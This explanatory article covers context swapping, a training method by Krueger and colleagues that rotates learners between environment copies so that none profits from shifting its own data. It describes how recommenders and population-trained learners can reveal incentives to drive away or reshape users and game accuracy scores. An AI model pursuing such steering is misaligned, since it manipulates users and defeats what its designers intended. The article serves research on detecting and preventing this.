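# Context swapping: rotating learners between environments so that none benefits from its own influence

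## What problem is context swapping meant to solve?

Context swapping is a way of training machine-learning systems whose behaviour can change the data they later receive. It trains several learners (separately trained models with their own parameters) in parallel copies of an environment, and moves each learner to another copy at every step or at set times. The next learner in a copy inherits any changes the previous one made, so no learner should benefit from its own changes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) proposed the technique in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. It worked in their two very small test environments but failed in their simulated news recommender.

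Suppose a company measures its news recommender by how accurately it predicts what users will click. The recommender's score can rise because it gets better at predicting users, or because the users become easier to predict. The second can happen if the readers who are hard to predict leave, or if those who stay develop narrower tastes.

A recommender's accuracy alone can't tell us whether its model improved or its users changed. In a made-up example, half the users are steady readers, whose next click the recommender predicts correctly 90% of the time, and half are restless readers, whose next click it predicts correctly 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 75%. A better model that predicted restless readers' clicks correctly 84% of the time would raise overall accuracy to 87%. The old model would also reach 87% if the recommender drove restless readers away until steady ones outnumbered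 them nine to one, or if it showed restless readers articles that narrowed their tastes until the model could predict their clicks correctly 84% of the time.

### Shift that a system causes itself

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, meaning that the kinds of cases a system encounters, and how often each occurs, stay the same. A change in this distribution is called distributional shift. Much of it has causes outside the system. For example, a crash predictor trained on summer data will encounter snowy roads in winter whatever it predicts. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for a change in the data caused by the learner's own behaviour.

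ADS takes two forms in the recommender. If *x* is the user and *y* is the article the user clicks, the distribution of the data is P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*), where P(*x*) is how often each kind of user turns up and P(*y* | *x*) is how likely that kind of user is to click each article. A change in P(*x*) is covariate shift. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. A change in P(*y* | *x*) is concept shift, in which the same people come to want different things. Krueger and colleagues cite the illusory truth effect as an example. People who have seen a false story once find it more credible afterwards, so they presumably click on more stories like it.

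*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) provides experimental evidence that a feed can change its users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of the platform X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinion towards more conservative positions. It also led users to follow conservative activist accounts, and the paper reports that users kept following these accounts after the algorithm was off. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had found no political effect, so the size of the influence probably varies considerably between platforms. Context swapping is aimed at the further possibility that an algorithm becomes more accurate by changing people, and that its training favours doing so. The X experiment does not show that either happened.

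### Why the score cannot settle it

Some systems exist to cause such shift, so banning all of it would be a mistake. A working collision alarm makes drivers brake, which prevents the crash it predicted. Hospitals use models to predict which discharged patients will soon return, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes how a high-risk prediction can trigger follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Some American school districts use predictions in much the same way to help pupils who are unlikely to graduate, an example discussed in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026).

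In these cases accuracy is misleading. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that a correct warning followed by a successful intervention looks like a wrong prediction, because the bad outcome never happens. Scoring by accuracy therefore penalizes a useful alarm for the change it causes, and rewards a recommender that has driven away readers whose choices were hard to predict.

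Krueger and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the designers' purpose. The alarm was meant to reduce crashes, whereas the recommender was meant to predict the interests of the users it already had, so replacing or reshaping those users to improve its accuracy is a form of cheating. But the designers specified only the goal of high accuracy, not how to achieve it.

One could try to make the score account for how a system achieves its results by penalising every unwanted side effect. Krueger and colleagues consider a full list of such effects intractable in real settings. They find learning the score from human judgements more promising, but it has the same problem, since a system can also earn better judgements by changing the people who judge. Their own approach keeps the score as it is and changes what the training process can learn from it.

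### Incentives: present, revealed, pursued

Context swapping needs terms that distinguish three things people often confuse. The incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict can serve as an example.

The incentive to drive some users away is *present* if doing so would raise the score, and *absent* otherwise. This depends on the environment and the score. If some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, the incentive is present whatever algorithm the company uses.

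The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to drive such users away more often than would happen by chance. It is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. For a recommender trained on each click separately, with no record of who came back the next day, the incentive is still present, but training provides no signal linking its recommendations to the later make-up of the audience. Withholding the test set from a model works in the same way, because memorising the answers would still raise the test score, but the model has no access to them.

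Finally, the incentive is *pursued* if the learner does drive the users away, and *eschewed* if it does not. A learner may eschew an incentive that its training has revealed, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles will make restless readers leave, or because changing their tastes improves its performance more.

A learner may not pursue an incentive that its training reveals, which makes safety checks hard to interpret. If a recommender does not manipulate its audience, its training may have hidden the incentive to do so, or it may not yet be capable enough to exploit that incentive. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", environments so small that a learner would almost certainly act on a revealed incentive.

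Hiding an incentive is also different from forbidding a behaviour. A recommender with no revealed incentive to change its readers' interests may still change them by accident, but it has no reason to keep them the same. A system punished for every change in its readers would have a reason to keep them as they are, which is also a kind of steering. Krueger and colleagues want to leave room for readers to change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument or new evidence. Context swapping was therefore never meant to stop all shift, and a fair test is whether it removes the shift that comes from pursuing the incentive.

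### The training terms

The experiments draw on ideas from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. After each action, the learner receives a *reward*, a number that training is designed to increase. Supervised learning, in which the system learns to match given answers, instead uses a *loss*, which training is designed to reduce. The learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, often a set of probabilities.

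How much later rewards count depends on the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1. Training aims at the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the present reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value. At γ = 0 everything after the first term vanishes, and a learner trained that way is *myopic*. Since changing the environment pays off only later, a myopic learner ought to have no use for ADS. Krueger and colleagues found that real myopia is harder to build than setting γ to zero suggests.

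Krueger and colleagues' reinforcement-learning tests use two learning rules. REINFORCE adjusts the policy directly. After each action, the learner changes its parameters to make that action more likely if the reward was high and less likely if it was negative. Q-learning instead keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to explore. With γ = 0, each action's estimate in their version is the average of the immediate rewards that have followed that action so far.

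Either rule can serve as the *inner loop*, the ordinary step-by-step training of each learner. Many projects add a slower *outer loop* that compares learners and changes or replaces them. The *interval*, T, is the number of inner steps between consecutive outer steps.

The outer loop that matters most here is population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. PBT trains a population of learners side by side and ranks them at intervals. In the common version, it replaces each learner in the worst 20% with a copy of one from the best 20%, including its parameters and settings. PBT then perturbs settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), typically multiplying them by 1.2 or 0.8. On a set of 3D game levels, PBT raised one learning system from 93% to 106% of human performance.

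Krueger and colleagues note two features that give PBT an unusually strong influence on what the learners become. It copies the learners' parameters, whereas most outer loops only tune settings, and it does so many times within one training run. A recommender whose audience has become easy to predict will rank high and be copied, even if nothing in its inner loop rewarded it for changing the audience. Selection among the learners can therefore reveal an incentive that was hidden from each of them, even though the score has not changed.

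### Origins, and a neighbouring idea

Krueger and colleagues began the work in March or April 2018. In May 2019, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues presented a short version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a safety workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was a co-author. A reading-group notice from that month on Talks.cam (2019), Cambridge University's listing of talks, calls the technique "Environment Swapping". The notice illustrates the problem with a system that predicts when someone will want coffee. The system has learned that the person drinks coffee in the morning, so it wakes them when they try to sleep in, which makes its prediction come true.

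The longer paper, without Legg as a co-author, followed in September 2020. In the 2019 abstract, meta-learning (training with an outer loop) *creates* a hidden incentive, whereas in the 2020 paper it reveals one that was already there. The later wording is more useful because it directs attention to incentives already present in systems that have behaved well so far.

By then a closely related field had started. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, February 2020) gave a general mathematical treatment of predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model with parameters θ produces its own data distribution, D(θ), and the quantity to minimise is the model's average loss on that distribution, called performative risk.

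Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, split this risk in two. If D(φ) is the distribution under the current model φ, then for a new model θ

risk of θ on D(θ) = risk of θ on D(φ) + [risk of θ on D(θ) − risk of θ on D(φ)].

They call lowering the first term *learning* and lowering the bracket *steering*. In the invented example above, a recommender that only drives readers away still has a 25% error on the old audience, and steering subtracts 12 points. *Performative Power* (2022) applies the same split to firms, which can lower their risk by steering people "towards more predictable behavior".

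A coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how a system can cause shift without exploiting it. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the underlying pattern and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Repeated retraining on the latest data settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but performative risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

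As an illustration, when μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and X = +1, retraining ends with a forecast of 75%, and the outcome does occur 75% of the time. The forecast's influence has raised that chance from 70%, but the model has only followed the shift. The risk-minimising model forecasts 83% when the true chance is 77%. Its forecast is further from the truth, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

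Krueger says that ADS is somewhat more general than performative prediction because it also covers systems that act without predicting anything. He also says that researchers on performative prediction have been slow to take up the incentive to cause shift, which was the point of the 2020 paper. That gap has narrowed, since steering comes close to that incentive. The basic theory of performative prediction also has no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Context swapping only makes sense where a learner's effects on an environment persist, because otherwise its successor would have nothing to inherit.

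The two lines of work also tend to apply the same mathematics to different goals. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the risk-minimising model as usually the more desirable one, since no other model has a lower loss. Krueger and colleagues treat the forecast of 83% as the failure to prevent, because the designers wanted the coin to be predicted and not bent.

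## How do learners built to ignore the future come to invest in it?

Krueger and colleagues built two unit tests in which a learner can score better later only by scoring worse now. A learner that keeps accepting the lower score is exploiting auto-induced shift. Learners almost never did this under plain training, but many began to when the researchers added population-based training (PBT).

The result matters for any safeguard that depends on optimisation actually being short-sighted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such safeguard, which combines short-sighted optimisation with approval that takes a longer view. It aims to keep reinforcement learning from producing multi-step plans that earn high reward but that humans would not want, even when humans cannot detect the problem.

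### A wrong prediction that pays off later

The supervised test has no inputs. At every step the learner predicts two numbers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, which the environment draws from normal distributions with mean zero. The variance of *y*₂ is always 1, while the variance of *y*₁ is σ² when a hidden state is 1 and zero when it is 0. The next state is 0 if the learner's prediction for *y*₂ is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

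The loss is the squared error. When a target has mean zero and variance *v*, a constant prediction *c* has an expected squared error of *v* + *c*², so the best prediction for the present step is zero for both targets. Raising the prediction for *y*₂ to just above 0.5 adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the present error and reduces the next step's error by σ². This lowers the long-run error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. With σ² = 1, for example, a learner that always predicts zero has an expected total error of 2 per step, while one that holds its prediction for *y*₂ just above 0.5 has an error of 1.25.

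One learner has the lower error because *y*₁ has stopped varying, not because it forecasts better. It predicts *y*₁ no more skilfully than before, and it predicts *y*₂ worse.

Ordinary gradient training does not produce this trick. Each update uses only the error at the present step, and on average that error pulls the prediction for *y*₂ towards zero. If the prediction is above 0.5, the error on *y*₁ falls one step later, but the update rule does not connect this fall to the earlier prediction.

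PBT makes the connection by ranking learners, which Krueger and colleagues did by loss on the last step of each interval. If a learner's prediction for *y*₂ was already above 0.5 one step earlier, its *y*₁ has no variance on that last step, and the learner tends to rank high. PBT then copies its parameters, including the prediction for *y*₂, over those of a weaker learner.

The inner loop still pulls the copied prediction back towards zero, but perhaps slowly. Krueger and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.001 for this test. By a rough calculation that is not in their paper, this shrinks the prediction by about 0.2% per step, so it would take about 90 steps to fall from 0.6 to 0.5. With an interval of 10, PBT would rank and copy the learners nine times in those 90 steps.

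### A game against one's own last move

The reinforcement-learning test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Krueger and colleagues' version, a single learner plays against its own previous action. That action is the state of the environment, and the learner cannot observe it.

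| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, cooperating earns 1/2 less than defecting, but it puts the learner in the lower row at the next step, where both rewards are higher by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. A learner that cooperates with a fixed probability *p* averages (*p* − 1)/2, so no fixed probability does better than always cooperating.

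Krueger and colleagues count a learner as failing this test if it cooperates more often than it defects, even though cooperation usually sounds like a good thing. The learner is meant to be myopic, and defecting always brings the higher present reward. A learner that cooperates gives up present reward to put its environment in a state where it will score better later, much as a recommender might lose some clicks today by driving away readers who would be hard to predict tomorrow.

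The size of the present cost is adjustable. The general formula for the reward is

reward = (1 if the previous action was to cooperate) + β × (1 if the present action is to cooperate) − 1/2,

and the table uses β = −1/2. At β = 0 cooperating would cost nothing, so a myopic learner might drift into it by chance. Above zero, cooperating would pay immediately and a myopic learner ought to do it. Krueger and colleagues ran these variants as baselines, to separate a real bias towards later reward from randomness or trouble with the optimisation. Only a negative β makes cooperation a sign that something other than the present reward is shaping the learner. It also has to stay above −1, since below that cooperating costs more than it later returns.

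### Why plain training passes

REINFORCE, the inner loop in this test, adjusts a single parameter, which a standard S-shaped function converts into a probability of defecting.

The learner's previous action does affect its present reward, so one might expect REINFORCE to pick up the benefit of having cooperated. On average it does not. Having cooperated at the previous step adds 1 to the reward whether the learner now cooperates or defects, so it gives neither action an advantage. If *p* is the probability of cooperating, the average push on the policy's parameter, before multiplying by the learning rate, is

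*p*(1 − *p*) × (reward for cooperating − reward for defecting) = −*p*(1 − *p*)/2.

The push is the same size in both rows of the table and always favours defection. This matches Krueger and colleagues' observation that, without an outer loop, REINFORCE learners almost never revealed the incentive to cooperate.

The formula also shows that the inner loop pushes a learner only weakly towards defection when the learner almost always cooperates. The push is 0.125 at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.005 at *p* = 0.99. If some other process brings a learner close to constant cooperation, the inner loop will take a long time to undo it.

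### What population-based training changes

Krueger and colleagues then added PBT to the same learners. They used it to tune the learning rate, which started at values between 0.01 and 1.0. They ranked the learners by their reward on the last step of each interval and tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed the test.

Krueger and colleagues had expected both factors to matter. Short intervals give the outer loop more chances to act on the population. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, which PBT can then preserve and copy.

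Population size matters because a larger population usually includes a learner that starts out more cooperative. Each learner's parameter is drawn from a standard normal distribution, so its initial probability of cooperating is usually near one half, but more extreme for a few learners. By a calculation that is not in the paper, the most cooperative learner typically starts out cooperating about 82% of the time in a population of 10, 92% in a population of 100, and 96% in a population of 1,000. At 96%, the inner loop pushes a learner towards defection only about a seventh as strongly as at 50%.

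This explains where cooperators come from and why they last, but not why PBT ranks them above defectors. Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The outer loop's rankings may reflect the consequences of actions over a longer period than the inner loop does. They may also be influenced by a correlation between a learner's present policy and the state its earlier actions left behind. To test these proposals, Krueger and colleagues looked for algorithms that had one of these properties without the other.

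### A longer horizon

For the longer horizon, REINFORCE replaced PBT as the outer loop, adjusting the learners' parameters to increase the sum of the rewards over the last T steps. The inner loop was still fully myopic. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

The reward table explains the pattern. Over T steps from the same starting state, a learner that always cooperates pays 1/2 at every step and gets 1 back for each cooperation except the last, whose benefit arrives after the period has ended. Compared with constant defection it gains

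(T − 1) − T/2 = T/2 − 1.

At T = 1 this gain is −1/2, so the outer loop adds to the inner loop's push towards defection. The gain is zero at T = 2 and 4 at T = 10. By this arithmetic, an outer loop of this kind starts to favour cooperation at T = 3, though it still has to outweigh that push from the inner loop.

A longer horizon can help cooperators under PBT too, even though PBT ranks learners on only one reward per interval. Suppose one learner switches to cooperation in a population where all have been defecting. On its first cooperative step it earns −1 while the others earn −1/2. If PBT ranks the learners at every step, the cooperator comes last and disappears. If PBT ranks them after every second step, the cooperator's first step has already moved it into the better state by the time it is ranked. It then earns 0 while the others earn −1/2, so it comes first and PBT copies it.

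But learners trained with PBT also failed the test at T = 1, where the outer loop's horizon is no longer than the inner loop's. Shorter intervals also produced more failures, the opposite of what we would expect if the longer horizon were the main cause. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because shorter intervals also mean more rounds of copying, but something besides the horizon must contribute to the failures.

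### Habits and the states they leave behind

The other mechanism works because a learner that is likely to cooperate now was probably also likely to cooperate a moment ago, so it is probably already in the better state. Its present reward reflects that state, which its present action did not produce.

This advantage doesn't affect REINFORCE because it compares different actions by the same learner, and the state adds equally to the reward for each action. PBT compares different learners, each with its own state, so its ranking includes the benefit a habitual cooperator gets from its past cooperation and the harm a habitual defector suffers from its past defection.

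A single step is enough to show the difference. Suppose two learners have steady policies, one cooperating 90% of the time and the other 10%. If we work through the possible pairs of actions in the reward table, the cooperative learner has the higher reward in about 81% of one-step comparisons, the other has it in about 16%, and they tie in the rest. So PBT at T = 1 will usually copy cooperators over defectors, even though defecting would have given every learner a higher reward on that step.

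Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that have no inner loop and always take the same action until PBT replaces them. At every step, PBT ranks the learners and replaces the worst with a copy of the best. All five have been cooperating and earning 0 when learner 1 switches to defection. Krueger and colleagues describe the first two steps and say that the cycle repeats. The sequence below extends their example using the same rules and breaks ties arbitrarily.

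| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 2 replaces 1 |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2 |
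| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2 |

By step 6 everyone is cooperating again, and from step 7 everyone earns 0. Defection spreads at first because a learner that has just switched to it gets the highest reward in the table. But that reward is available only in the state that follows cooperation, so a learner that keeps defecting gets it only once. PBT copies learner 1's policy to learner 2 but not its state, so learner 2 also gets the high reward once. After that, both defectors earn −1/2 for each further defection and rank below the cooperators.

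At steps 4 and 6, a learner that has just returned to cooperation ranks lowest because its environment is still in the state that its defection caused. Replacing this learner does not reduce cooperation, since the replacement also cooperates.

The example begins with a cooperative population, so it shows how cooperation survives, not how it starts. Starting is harder at T = 1, where a lone cooperator among established defectors is eliminated at once. But cooperation can spread from a more mixed start. Suppose a large population is split equally between constant cooperators and constant defectors, and half of each group starts in the better state. If we again leave out the inner loop and copy the best 20% over the worst 20% at every step, cooperators first fall from 50% to 30% of the population, because those that started in the worse state rank last. They begin to recover at the third step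 and make up the whole population after nine. This calculation is not in the paper, but it fits the finding that PBT needs a large enough population. A small population can easily lose its few strong cooperators in the first steps, before their advantage shows.

In the real test, the inner loop also keeps moving every learner towards defection. When intervals are long, it can make many updates before PBT next ranks the population, but at T = 1 it makes only one.

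### Q-learning without an outer loop

If a correlation between habit and state can produce cooperation, an outer loop may not be necessary. Krueger and colleagues tested this with myopic Q-learners, which explored 10% of the time and otherwise took whichever action had the higher average reward so far.

If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection whatever the learner did now, cooperating would average −1/2 and defecting 0, so the learner would defect. But a learner that usually cooperates mostly does so after cooperating, which earns 0, while one that usually defects mostly does so after defecting, which earns −1/2. Comparing these average rewards makes cooperation look better, although defecting would earn more at any given step.

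Q-learning failed the test in 10 of 30 runs when Krueger and colleagues arranged a special start. They gave each learner one invented memory of defecting after defection and earning −1/2, and set the initial state to cooperation, which would normally happen half the time. Without this kind of start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that myopic Q-learning can end up cooperating, but gives no reason to think it often would.

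In the failing runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, learners cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time, and the estimates for both actions stayed close to −0.07. In the other runs, the estimates were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. The main runs lasted 3,000 steps. Some learners were still cooperating in runs of 50,000 steps, but Krueger and colleagues have no proof that they would do so forever.

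It may seem odd that the two estimates should end up almost equal. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why. Assume that an exploring learner picks either action with equal chance, so that it takes its favoured action 95% of the time. Assume also that it keeps the same favourite for long stretches, and let *f* be the share of the time when that favourite is cooperation. Then, as shares of all steps,

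cooperate = 0.95*f* + 0.05(1 − *f*)

cooperate after cooperating = 0.9025*f* + 0.0025(1 − *f*)

defect after cooperating = 0.0475.

If cooperation were always the favourite (*f* = 1), cooperating would average −0.05 and defecting 0.45, because nearly every exploratory defection would follow cooperation. The learner would soon switch its favourite to defection. Repeated defections would then earn −1/2 each, lowering the estimate for defecting until cooperation became the favourite again.

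The two estimates are equal when *f* is just under 94%. The learner then cooperates on 89.4% of all steps. It earns 0 on 94.7% of those steps and −1 on the rest, an average of −0.053. It defects on the other 10.6% of steps, earning 1/2 on 44.7% of them and −1/2 on the rest, which also averages −0.053.

These results are close to the reported −0.07 and 80 to 90%. The remaining gap probably comes from the assumption of long stretches. Short bursts of defection would make the learner change actions more often, which lowers the level of cooperation at which the estimates balance. Even without that assumption, two equal estimates must both equal the learner's average reward, which is (*p* − 1)/2. An average reward of −0.07 means that the learner cooperates 86% of the time, which is within the reported range.

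The same equations help explain why some runs ended in cooperation and others in defection. When *f* is between about 6% and 94%, cooperation has the higher estimate, so *f* rises. Below about 6%, defection has the higher estimate, so *f* falls to zero. At zero, the equations give estimates of −0.45 for defecting and −0.95 for cooperating, close to the values in the runs that passed. Early in training, the learner probably changes its favourite action so often that its present action is a poor guide to its previous one, which gives defection an advantage. The invented memory offsets that advantage by making defection look bad from the start.

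### The same rewards as Newcomb's problem

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) provide a more general theory of such behaviour in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They study environments in which rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its action. These environments are named after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory in which a person may take either one opaque box or that box plus a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the person to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise.

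In Bell and colleagues' simplified version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box brings 0 or 10 and taking both brings 5 or 15. In each case, the probability of getting the higher amount equals the policy's probability of taking one box. Dividing these rewards by 10 and subtracting 1 gives exactly the unit test's reward table, with cooperating in place of taking one box. The unit test uses the learner's actual previous action instead of a prediction, but this makes little difference if the policy changes slowly.

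Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the learner follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only always taking both boxes qualifies, because it always brings 5 more than taking one. Bell and colleagues prove that value-based learners such as Q-learning, if they keep exploring but become greedier over time, can settle only on ratifiable policies. In the unit test, that would mean defection. They also show that in some environments such a learner never settles on any policy, although the frequencies of its actions may still converge. Similarly, the favoured action of Krueger and colleagues' cooperating Q-learners keeps changing while their overall rate of cooperation stays high. The theorem does not cover these learners directly, since their exploration rate stays at 10%.

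Bell and colleagues want algorithms that can learn the policy with the highest reward, which in Newcomb's problem is to take one box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) concludes from their result that learners in such environments need procedures that evaluate policies more directly, instead of learning only the values of single actions. PBT does something similar by ranking whole learners, which is how it finds the policy with the higher long-run reward. Krueger and colleagues count that policy as a failure because they wanted a learner that does not use its present actions to improve its future circumstances.

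## How does context swapping work?

Context swapping changes only where a learner goes after it has acted. The rewards, the inner loop and the outer loop stay the same.

Suppose a company trains 20 recommenders on 20 separate audiences and rotates them. A recommender that drives away unpredictable readers leaves the next recommender an audience that is easier to predict, then moves to an audience that another recommender has just left.

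### The procedure

Krueger and colleagues train N learners in N copies of the same environment, or of similar ones. If we number both learners and copies from 0 to N − 1, learner *i* inhabits copy *j* at time step *t*, where

*j* = (*i* + *t*) mod N.

Here "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N, so a learner in the last copy moves next to copy 0. Training then repeats the following steps:

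1. Each learner enters the copy that the formula assigns to it.
2. It makes one observation, takes one action and receives one reward. The action may change the state of the copy.
3. The inner loop updates the learner using that reward.
4. If T steps have passed since the last outer step, the outer loop compares the learners and changes or replaces some of them.
5. The time step goes up by one, and every learner moves to the next copy.

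When a learner moves, it keeps its parameters, and the state stays with the copy of the environment. In a simulation, moving a learner only means connecting it to a different copy.

With four learners, copy 0 hosts learner 0, then learners 3, 2 and 1, and then learner 0 again. Under this formula, learner *i* − 1 always takes over the copy that learner *i* leaves, and learner N − 1 takes over from learner 0.

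Krueger and colleagues set two conditions. First, N should be larger than the interval T, so that a learner visits each copy at most once before the next outer step, although N = T would also achieve this. Second, the copies must not influence one another, since otherwise a learner's changes to one copy could affect the next copy it visits.

### An investment becomes a gift

In the prisoner's dilemma test, cooperating lowers the present reward by 1/2 and raises the next reward in that copy of the environment by 1. A learner that stays in the same copy therefore gains 1/2 overall, but if it moves to another copy, it loses 1/2 and its successor gains the 1.

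This matters even more under PBT, which ranks learners against each other. As Krueger and colleagues explain, cooperating under rotation raises the successor's fitness and so lowers the cooperator's relative fitness. The cooperator loses 1/2 and a rival gains 1. With N learners, each act of cooperation therefore lowers the cooperator's score relative to the average of the others by 1/2 + 1/(N − 1). That is 0.75 with five learners, 0.61 with ten and just over 0.5 with a thousand.

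Rotation counters both mechanisms that Krueger and colleagues proposed to explain the failures under PBT. One was the outer loop's longer horizon. Without rotation, a learner that cooperates for T steps gains T/2 − 1 over a constant defector (4 when T = 10). With rotation, it loses T/2 (5 when T = 10), because it receives none of the benefit of its cooperation.

The other mechanism was the correlation between a learner's habits and the state it finds. Without rotation, a learner that cooperates 90% of the time beats one that cooperates 10% of the time in about 81% of one-step comparisons. If rotation puts both into copies whose previous inhabitants cooperated half the time, independently of each other, the more cooperative learner wins only about a quarter of the comparisons and loses about two thirds. This last calculation is not in the paper.

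In this test, rotation removes each learner's incentive to cooperate, because cooperating no longer raises that learner's own score at any later time. Cooperation still benefits the population as a whole. Myopic training only hides the incentive, so an outer loop can reveal it again.

### How alike successive learners must be

Cooperators can still do well under rotation if they tend to follow other cooperators. The following derivation, which is not in Krueger and colleagues' paper, shows how strong that tendency must be.

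Take a population in which each learner either always cooperates or always defects. Let *q*_C be the probability that a cooperator enters a copy whose previous inhabitant cooperated, and *q*_D the same probability for a defector. From the reward table, their average rewards are

cooperator: *q*_C − 1

defector: *q*_D − 1/2.

The difference *r* = *q*_C − *q*_D is the assortment. It measures how much likelier a cooperator is than a defector to follow a cooperator. Subtracting the first average from the second gives

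defector's reward − cooperator's reward = 1/2 − *r*.

So cooperators earn more on average only if *r* is greater than 1/2.

Without rotation, each learner follows itself. A constant cooperator always finds a copy in the better state and a constant defector never does, so *r* = 1 and cooperators lead by 1/2. In practice *r* is slightly lower, because training sometimes changes a learner's policy between steps. With rotation, the previous inhabitant is a different learner. If the order of the cycle is random, *r* averages −1/(N − 1). This is slightly below zero because a cooperator has one fewer cooperator to follow than a defector has. The gap of 1/2 − *r* then equals the 1/2 + 1/(N − 1) found above.

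Real learners in this test cooperate with some probability instead of always or never. The same condition holds if *r* is the slope of a regression line that predicts the previous inhabitant's probability of cooperating from the present inhabitant's. Without rotation, the two probabilities are equal as long as the policy has not changed, so the slope is 1.

A high level of cooperation does not mean that *r* is high. If 99 of 100 learners cooperate, almost every cooperator follows a cooperator, but so does the single defector. Biologists have a measure that makes the same correction. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives it as

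*R* = (*Q* − *Q̄*)/(1 − *Q̄*),

where *Q* is the probability that the individual performing a behaviour and the one affected by it carry identical copies of the gene behind the behaviour, and *Q̄* is the same probability for two random members of the population. If the two probabilities are equal, *R* is zero, however alike the whole population is.

### Hamilton's rule

Biologists know the condition *r* > 1/2 as a case of Hamilton's rule, which describes when selection favours a behaviour that costs one individual and benefits another. The behaviour spreads if

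*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost, *b* the benefit and *r* the relatedness between the two individuals. In the prisoner's dilemma test *b* = 1 and *c* = 1/2, so cooperation spreads if *r* > 1/2.

The rule goes back to Hamilton's *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964), which models how relatives affect one another's fitness. Its coefficient of relationship measures the proportion of an individual's genes that a relative shares as replicas. The model predicts some restraint on selfish competition, since an animal that helps a close relative also helps copies of its own genes.

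Later work extended the rule beyond families. In the prisoner's dilemma, *Evolution of Cooperation* treats *r* as the likelihood that individuals meet others of their own type, which can arise with or without kinship. *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture* uses the definition given above, in which *r* is the difference between the share of cooperators that cooperators meet and the share that defectors meet, and equates this difference with the regression slope. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the most general form of the rule covers all cases of natural selection, although biologists can reasonably disagree about how much such an abstract rule explains.

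The same rule applies even though a learner and its successor never meet, unlike the helper and the helped in many textbook cases, who are present at the same time. *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* describes games in which an individual alters the environment and so affects the fitness of a relative in a later generation.

Habitat construction by animals is a closer parallel. *The factors that favor adaptive habitat construction versus non‐adaptive environmental conditioning* simulated individual organisms to study when selection favours improving a habitat. Selection favoured construction more when the benefits were likelier to go to the builder or its close relatives, which fits examples such as the burrows of mole rats. Rotation is like moving every mole rat to a stranger's burrow as soon as it finishes digging, so that the burrow is as useful as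 before but selection no longer favours the digger.

The rule also gives a threshold for Krueger and colleagues' other test settings. In the supervised test, a prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the current error and reduces the next error by σ², so selection favours it if *r* > 0.25/σ². With σ² = 1 the threshold is only 1/4, so rotation has to break the link between successive learners more thoroughly than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma with β between −1 and 0, the threshold is −β, so at β = 0 any positive assortment favours cooperation.

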